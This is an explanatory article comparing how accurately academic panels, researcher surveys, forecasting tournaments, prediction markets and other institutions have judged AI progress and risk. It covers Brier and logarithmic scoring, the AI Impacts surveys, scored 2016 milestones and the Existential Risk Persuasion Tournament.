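# Which institutions have judged AI risk reliably: panels, forecasters, markets, think tanks, governments and AI companies compared

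## How a judgment about AI risk can be checked

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its makers cannot control. Most of that harm lies in the future, so the debate relies largely on published judgments about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. Academic panels, forecasting tournaments, prediction markets, think tanks, governments and AI companies all issue such judgments. They disagree, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, and laws and product launches depend on which of them officials and executives believe.

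A growing number of judgments about AI risk are now old enough to compare with what happened. But someone who gave 70% to an event that never happened has not necessarily made a mistake, and someone who was right may have been lucky or answered an easy question. Meteorologists faced this problem long before people argued about AI, and they developed some of the most useful tools for dealing with it.

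### Forecasts, measurements and probabilities of catastrophe

A forecast of capability or adoption states what AI systems will be able to do, or how many people will use them, by some date. One example is "An AI system will score above 90% on this benchmark by 31 December", where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. Such a claim is easy to check once the date arrives, provided somebody wrote down beforehand how to decide the answer. Forecasters call a question "resolved" once its answer has been decided under that rule. The date may be a few weeks or several decades away.

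A measurement concerns a model that already exists. For example, a laboratory might give half of its volunteers a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, then compare how well they plan an experiment. The difference between the groups is the model's "uplift". A second team with access to the same model can check the result by repeating the test, without waiting years. It is harder to check whether the test captures the danger. Volunteers who plan well on paper may fail to carry out the experiment, and testers who give up early may miss an ability that a more patient user finds later. Repeating the test will not resolve these doubts, but experience after the model's release might.

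A probability of catastrophe is the chance somebody assigns to AI killing most people, or permanently taking control from them, by some distant year. Outcomes provide little evidence of whether that probability was accurate, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk for this century at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the century ends safely. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so an observer who began by trusting them equally would now favour the second by only about 53 to 47.

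### Deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. An insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

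Eight decades later Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American policy research institute RAND, gave a definition of "deep uncertainty" that later work on the subject still uses. It covers any decision where the analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the model of how the main driving forces relate to each other
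- the probabilities to put on the variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

With AI risk, the model, the probabilities and the values are all in dispute. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts modelling AI risk with modelling asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate the energy of an impact to its frequency, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as comparison groups, but none of these contains a case of humans losing control of a machine cleverer than themselves. Estimates of the probability of extinction differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other. People who agree on the probabilities could still disagree on values,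 for example over whether to ban the release of models that anyone can download, which would deprive people of benefits today to protect against a harm that may never arrive.

The essay concludes that governments should leave such probabilities out of policy altogether. Lempert and his colleagues instead stopped asking for the best forecast. They use computers to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures and look for a "robust" strategy, one that does reasonably well in most of those futures and by the standards of most of the parties, even if it is not the best in any of them. Climate and disaster planners use the method widely, but its suitability for the most advanced AI is largely untested, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) takes a similar but less technical approach, recommending that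 regulators have the means to act early and then adjust as conditions change.

Not all questions about AI involve deep uncertainty, because some are less unique than others. Predicting next spring's score on a benchmark with five years of history is much closer to the insurer's problem than predicting extinction by 2100, so a numerical forecast is justified for the benchmark score.

### Scoring a forecast

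Knight also noted that when nobody can group the events, one can still group a given person's decisions, because the quality of that person's judgment is fairly stable. He thought this worked only within narrow limits, but every forecasting record relies on the same reasoning.

To turn a record into a number, forecasters mostly use a formula from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to announce anything except what they believed. Take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is complete confidence in the wrong answer every time, and 50% on everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and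 "no rain" together, so it ran from 0 to 2.)

Forecasters can expect their best score, which is the lowest, when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term measures how unpredictable the question itself is, and forecasters cannot reduce it through skill.

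The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln *p* if the event occurred and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. It is never positive, and closer to zero is better. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

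Here are six invented questions, each about whether AI systems will pass a certain mark by the end of the year. Each question has four answers, two from people and two from mechanical rules.

| Question | Passed? | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | "No change" rule | Trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 95% | 10% | 80% |
| 3 | no | 40% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
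| 4 | no | 40% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | no | 40% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | yes | 40% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | | −0.58 | −0.69 | −1.20 | −0.22 |

The bold forecaster beats the cautious one on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes the bold forecaster's mistaken 2% on question 6. That miss leaves the bold forecaster with about the same logarithmic score as someone who answered 50% to every question. Which forecaster is better depends on how much a confident miss matters, and it probably matters a lot when the question is about a danger that people want to be warned of.

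Calibration, a separate property, is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Six questions are far too few to judge this. Brier examined 85 rain forecasts and found that rain fell only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that modern weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated. Repeated feedback seems to help, but nobody gets it on forecasts of AI catastrophes.

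A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, but the forecast is clearly more useful. Its Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

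### Baselines and question sets

The trend rule in the last column of the table merely continues the recent rate of improvement, yet it scores much better than both people. Without that comparison, the bold forecaster's Brier score of 0.16 would look like evidence of skill.

The usual baselines are "no change", which assumes that things will stay as they are, and trend extrapolation. Brier made this kind of comparison in 1950. Ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, better than the 0.42 that a forecaster with no skill would have scored by saying 30%, the actual frequency of rain, every day. In AI, the baselines are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants failed to beat either one.

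Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. By the algebra above, a forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event still expects to score 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. So a score of 0.20 on one set may reflect better forecasting than 0.10 on another. The mix of questions also affects how forecasters rank within a single set. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about 5% events. Somebody who foresees every rare event perfectly but guesses on the coin flips averages 0.125. Somebody who has no insight into the rare events but improves modestly on the coin flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better. That ranking is the wrong way round for AI risk, where people most want to foresee the rare events.

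Organisers can partly adjust scores for question difficulty. One method subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score on it and adds back the average difficulty. ForecastBench, a running test of how well AI systems forecast, used this as its official measure until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). The forecasting platform Metaculus has a "peer score", which compares the logarithm of a forecaster's probability with the logarithm of the geometric mean of everyone else's probabilities on the same question. Both methods need a common pool of questions or a decent estimate of difficulty. An AI company's safety test and an academic survey usually share neither, so comparing how far each institution beat the simple rule available to it at the time makes more sense.

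Every scoring rule has difficulty detecting errors about rare events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares two imaginary forecasters who both know the true chance of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, the logarithmic score needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably rank the better one first, and the Brier score needs a trillion. The figures are that large partly because the questions differ, and a rough calculation puts the number at about a hundred thousand if both answer the same ones. That is still far more than any person will answer, so the essay is right that a habit of overstating tiny risks would not show up in anybody's record.

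### Experts and superforecasters

Much of the modern evidence on who forecasts well comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. His earlier work sorted forecasters by style of thought into "hedgehogs", who stay inside one domain and deliberately leave out others, and "foxes", who draw on several perspectives and sources. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that foxes tend to do better in forecasting competitions. Knowing a subject and forecasting it are therefore somewhat different skills, so it helps to distinguish domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, from superforecasters, who earned that name through accuracy in earlier tournaments.

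Those tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events of concern to its analysts, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and ranked the groups by Brier score. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project, which included Tetlock, won every year with volunteers. Short training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, and people in teams of ten to fifteen did better than people working alone. Each year the project took its most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. More than half of the total gain came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments, and less came from finding new information or correcting bias.

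The record is impressive, but only for short-term questions. They typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, and most of them concerned politics, conflict and economics. The later cases give mixed evidence on whether the skill carries over to a technology that changes every few months, and nobody can yet know whether it carries over to predictions about the year 2100.

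### Traps in grading

A poorly worded question can make a forecast hard to grade. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, has no agreed definition, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 could end in a dispute over what the term means. Outside AI, Mellers and colleagues note that in 2023 analysts still disagreed about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities. Organisers respond by writing rules that anyone can apply. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Forecasts on that question can be graded, but they predict what one philosopher will say instead of how the technology will develop.

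The selection of questions can also distort a forecasting record, though less visibly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often not the ones that matter for policy, which may take decades to resolve. Organisers tend to fill the gap with questions they can collect easily. In an early version of ForecastBench, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, according to a count reproduced by Paleka and colleagues. Forecasters also select which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that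 probability exactly, because answering would be expected to worsen their average.

Long deadlines also bias the sample. A question such as "Will an AI system do this before 2030?" can resolve early only as yes. Anyone who grades just the questions resolved by 2026 will therefore count too many events that happened, and forecasters may seem more timid about AI than they would on the full set. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in a published set of forecasting questions, at least 3.8% of which had resolved before their deadlines. Grading only questions that could have resolved either way by now avoids this bias.

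Karger and his colleagues want to avoid the wait for outcomes by using "reciprocal scoring", in which one team of proven forecasters predicts the median answer of another such team. Feedback then takes days. But the two teams can agree and both be wrong, and on extinction there is little evidence to correct either of them.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm in the record. If a panel warns that a model could help terrorists, the company adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the panel may appear to have been wrong. Telling the two apart takes evidence about whether anybody acted on the warning. Lempert and colleagues treat this problem as a defining feature of the long term, because people who live in the future will shape it by their own decisions and may react to forecasts. The best solution is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else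 happens first ("if the company adds no safeguards, 5%"). This solves only part of the problem, because a forecast can't be graded if its condition is never met.

### Who makes the judgments, and what they gain

AI companies mainly measure their own models, often against a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. The companies know the models better than anyone, but a bad result can delay a product they have spent heavily to build.

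Governments publish risk assessments and increasingly test models themselves. Officials have reason to be cautious because they are held responsible for disasters they failed to foresee, but they also want a strong domestic industry, which can make them less cautious.

Think tanks write scenarios and build models, and they depend on attention from funders and officials. A striking scenario can attract that attention years before anyone can check it. Some of their work is not meant as prediction. Rich Girven describes 52 runs of AI crisis exercises in which officials and engineers practised making decisions under deep uncertainty. The stated goal was preparedness, so a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts, would not be a suitable way to judge the exercises.

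When a prediction market contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at $0.60, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 60%. Traders profit from being right, unless the event would make the profit worthless. A commenter under the post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* reports a saying among professional traders that one should always bet against the end of the world, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Market prices for catastrophe are therefore likely to be too low.

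Forecasting tournaments reward people for giving accurate probabilities, which is about as good an incentive as exists in this field. Prizes for first place weaken it, because a forecaster who bets everything on one view of the world is more likely to win than one who reports honest probabilities. The winner of one 2022 contest admitted to betting this way.

Academic panels produce surveys and consensus reports. Their members' careers depend much more on their reputation among colleagues than on whether their forecasts come true, and few ever have their forecasts scored. They are also self-selected, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. That may raise their estimates of its dangers, though pride in their work could just as well lower them.

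## Academic panels and surveys of AI researchers

Academics have judged AI risk mainly through panels, whose members meet, argue and sign a single text, and surveys, which put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of researchers separately. Surveys produce dates and percentages, so their errors are much easier to identify than those of panels, which tend to answer in words such as "unlikely" or "no cause for concern".

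### Two panel reports

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked leading researchers to think about the long-term effects of their field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

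*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009), reports that members doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers cleverer than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They took misuse more seriously. Criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about its targets, so the panel wanted security research to begin before anyone tried it.

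The misuse warning has held up well. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. But the panel gave no date or probability, so nobody can say whether this came sooner or later than its members expected. Their scepticism about loss of control is just as hard to score.

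Their reason for feeling no urgency is easier to check. Horvitz and Selman contrasted the biologists of 1975, who faced a rush of new developments, with AI researchers, who found progress in their own field somewhat disappointing. Progress then picked up, and according to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

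The second panel wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which the university plans to continue for at least a century. Five of the panel's 17 members had also sat on the first panel, so the two reports are not independent. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and said that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

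Some of its other statements are specific enough to check against events. The panel observed that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application took years of specialised research. This was true in 2016, but by the end of 2022 the public could use a single system, ChatGPT, to write essays, translate and program. The panel also expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete by 2030. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all the cars there. The panel seems to have overestimated progress in vehicles and underestimated it in language systems, though it did notice that research was moving towards machines that could hold a conversation.

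A consensus text can also hide disagreement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of several hundred researchers on the same subjects, conducted a few months before the Stanford report appeared. Half of those who answered thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. A 5% chance in the long run does not contradict the panel's "no imminent threat", but someone who read only the panel's report would not have learned that so many researchers took the possibility seriously. Later panels, notably the one behind the government-backed International AI Safety Report, do more to record where their members disagree.

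### The surveys and the jump in 2023

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four rounds of the survey. Her team emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two rounds covered two conferences, and the third covered five conferences and a journal. The central question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks respondents to consider whether this is feasible, regardless of adoption.

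Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, for example by naming the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is the "median" in the headlines, though it is not the middle respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

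| Round | Responses | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace also ran a round of the survey in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's method, that the 2024 results were coming soon.

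The most common complaint about these surveys is that about 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not reply, and that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. Grace answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome, the same as everyone else. Researchers who had studied in Asia replied less often than others and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so equal response rates would probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier. Some trait that nobody measured could still have biased the results, but a large bias seems unlikely.

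The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival systems appeared in those fourteen months. They also found that respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the wider pool of respondents apparently did not cause the change.

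New systems are therefore the natural explanation, but answers to narrower questions in the same survey complicate it. Both rounds asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had worked out the date for "every task" by considering what machines still could not do, the two sets of answers should have moved by more similar amounts. It seems more likely that many respondents revised their general impression of how fast the field was moving.

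*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports similar evidence from a separate 2019 survey, which included some people who had also taken part in 2016. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. But a fourteen-year shift that could be noise shows how imprecisely these surveys estimate distant dates.

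Researchers' opinions about the speed of AI progress have probably shifted again since 2023, when about 35% of survey respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic and 38% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys are different, so the comparison is only rough.

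### Milestones from 2016

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and some of those dates have now passed. The table lists five of them alongside the first public system that clearly or arguably did what the question described.

| Milestone | Median date | Reached by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | early 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 | about six months early |
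| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | early 2022 | no system by that date | late |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | mid-2024 | Codex, August 2021 | about three years early |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | early 2026 | GPT-4, March 2023, if not ChatGPT before it | about three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | about 24 years early |

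Four of the five milestones came before their median forecast dates, and one came after. The Putnam result is the most striking, with DeepSeek's system scoring 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. But these five don't show that the researchers were too cautious about everything, because a milestone with a median date of 2050 can only have come early so far.

Grading also takes some judgment, because the survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, and outsiders can rarely know that. For example, the median forecast for AI beating the best human players of the computer game StarCraft II at least half the time was mid-2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but whether that made the milestone feasible depends on how strictly one reads it.

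The researchers look more accurate when all 32 milestones are counted. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that 10 had been reached by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The survey answers implied about 9. The researchers' Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better). It would have been 0.27 if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.26 if they had been closer by the same factor. On average, then, the researchers had the pace about right.

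The researchers were less successful at predicting which milestones would come first, though they showed some skill. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9 in 32) would have scored about 0.22, so the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved on a flat guess by only about 0.03. Levermore's method rounds many of their probabilities down, which may slightly understate their skill. Levermore also found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

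Since then the gap has widened most in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to master laundry early and the Putnam mathematics competition late, but it mastered the Putnam first. In 2023, respondents still thought it would take until about 2050 for AI to have even odds of being able to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a newer panel of experts underestimated AI's progress in coding too.

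### Every task or every occupation

In all three survey rounds, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation came more than sixty years after the date for every task, and in 2022 the gap was 104 years. These dates, shown in the two right-hand columns of the table, ought to be close together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too.

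Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance, and the gap is far too large and consistent for that. Even stranger, respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within 45 years, but when asked about the job of AI researcher, they did not reach 50% until 80 to 124 years out, depending on where they had studied.

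Grace and her colleagues do not know the cause, though Grace and colleagues offer several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who get the question about occupations first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then try to think of a job that machines would take over last. Picturing real jobs may make full automation seem further away.
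- Some may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may answer about when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore this.

If the last two explanations are right, the respondents asked about occupations may have thought harder about the obstacles, and their later date could be the more considered one. The later date could equally be the result of a confusing question, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

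A smaller change of wording also matters. Half of the respondents named the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for particular years, which is another way of describing the same curve. In 2023 the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the date moved after ChatGPT appeared. The headline figure of 2047 combines both sets of answers, which the researchers who ran the survey weight equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

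All this suggests that most respondents don't have a settled date in mind but work one out when asked. In 2016, a third said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when such machines would arrive. Respondents also seem not to know how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% believed their view of the date differed "not much" from the typical researcher's, although individual answers varied very widely.

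Averaging many people's answers largely cancels random errors, because some people guess too early and others too late, but it does not remove an error they all share. Grace and colleagues make the usual argument that a group can be accurate even when its members are not, while accepting that the framing effects count against the accuracy of any particular answer. But a change of wording that shifts the whole group's answers produces a shared error. Surveying ten times as many people would give a more precise average for each version of the question, and the two averages would still be decades apart.

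Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable, because bias from the wording should affect each round about equally if the wording stays the same. The forecast dates for both tasks and occupations moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, so it is reasonable to believe that researchers' timelines really did shorten. How far this shift is evidence about AI, and not only about researchers' opinions, depends on how well they understood the new systems.

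Grace also argues in the *FAQ* that policymakers have to guess about the future whenever they rush or restrain a technology, and that a large group of informed people probably guesses better than one official who does not admit to guessing. This is a fair defence of asking researchers, but it gives no reason to plan around 2047 in particular, and AI Impacts does not recommend doing so.

### Older predictions

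The surveys' dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so the only way to judge experts' accuracy at that range is to check older predictions. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like newer ones. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added little on this question.

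The weakest part of their argument is probably the sample. People who expect human-level AI in twenty years have more reason to publish a date than people who think it is too remote to discuss. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a historical review from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier optimism had failed. A collection of published dates would largely miss the experts who stayed silent. The review also finds that later writers have exaggerated how wild the best-known early predictions were.

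In surveys, which also reach people who would never have volunteered a date, the forecast horizon varies instead of staying about twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050. In the surveys by Grace and her colleagues, which set a harder standard, the even-odds date was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The last figure falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but the distance shrank by 21 years in seven, which would not happen if researchers repeated "about twenty years" each time.

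Most respondents to the oldest such poll were also right. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked experts when machines would reach something like human-level intelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them said it would take 50 years or more, and machines had not reached that level by 2022.

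## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It had far fewer participants than the AI Impacts surveys, where many respondents seem to have worked out a date on the spot. XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to weigh the benefits of faster science against its dangers.

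The organisers mixed questions about human extinction by 2100 with questions about the next few years, hoping that accuracy on the near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. It did not, because accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates of the long-run danger. The near-term answers are still useful for comparing superforecasters with domain experts on the same questions about AI.

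### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the economist who led the study, explains the recruitment and rules in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants decided who qualified. They accepted more AI experts than climate experts because more of the questions were about AI.

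Karger calls the experts a convenience sample. According to the full report, as quoted in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three declined Karger's invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and did not expect to enjoy the exercise.

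The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They debated on an online platform and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

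Participants explained their forecasts in more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. In 2022 the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, favours honest probabilities. For the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say.

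Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. A few people answered all 45. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions, while the Institute counts 172, presumably because the Institute treats each deadline as a separate question. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. For questions about a quantity or date, participants gave five values that they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

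The debates did not work well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and Karger says some exchanges read like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He would ask fewer questions next time. These problems make it hard to study persuasion, but they matter less for comparing accuracy, which requires only the final forecasts.

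The timing matters more. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

### The AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks for language models. MATH contains problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.

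| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but not all of the experts' misses were serious. The benchmark percentages are presumably the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. Over many such questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is close to the middle and hardly an error.

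The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written shortly before the contest in July 2025, noted that no AI system had yet achieved a gold-medal score, though Google's AlphaProof had already made substantial progress. Within days, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

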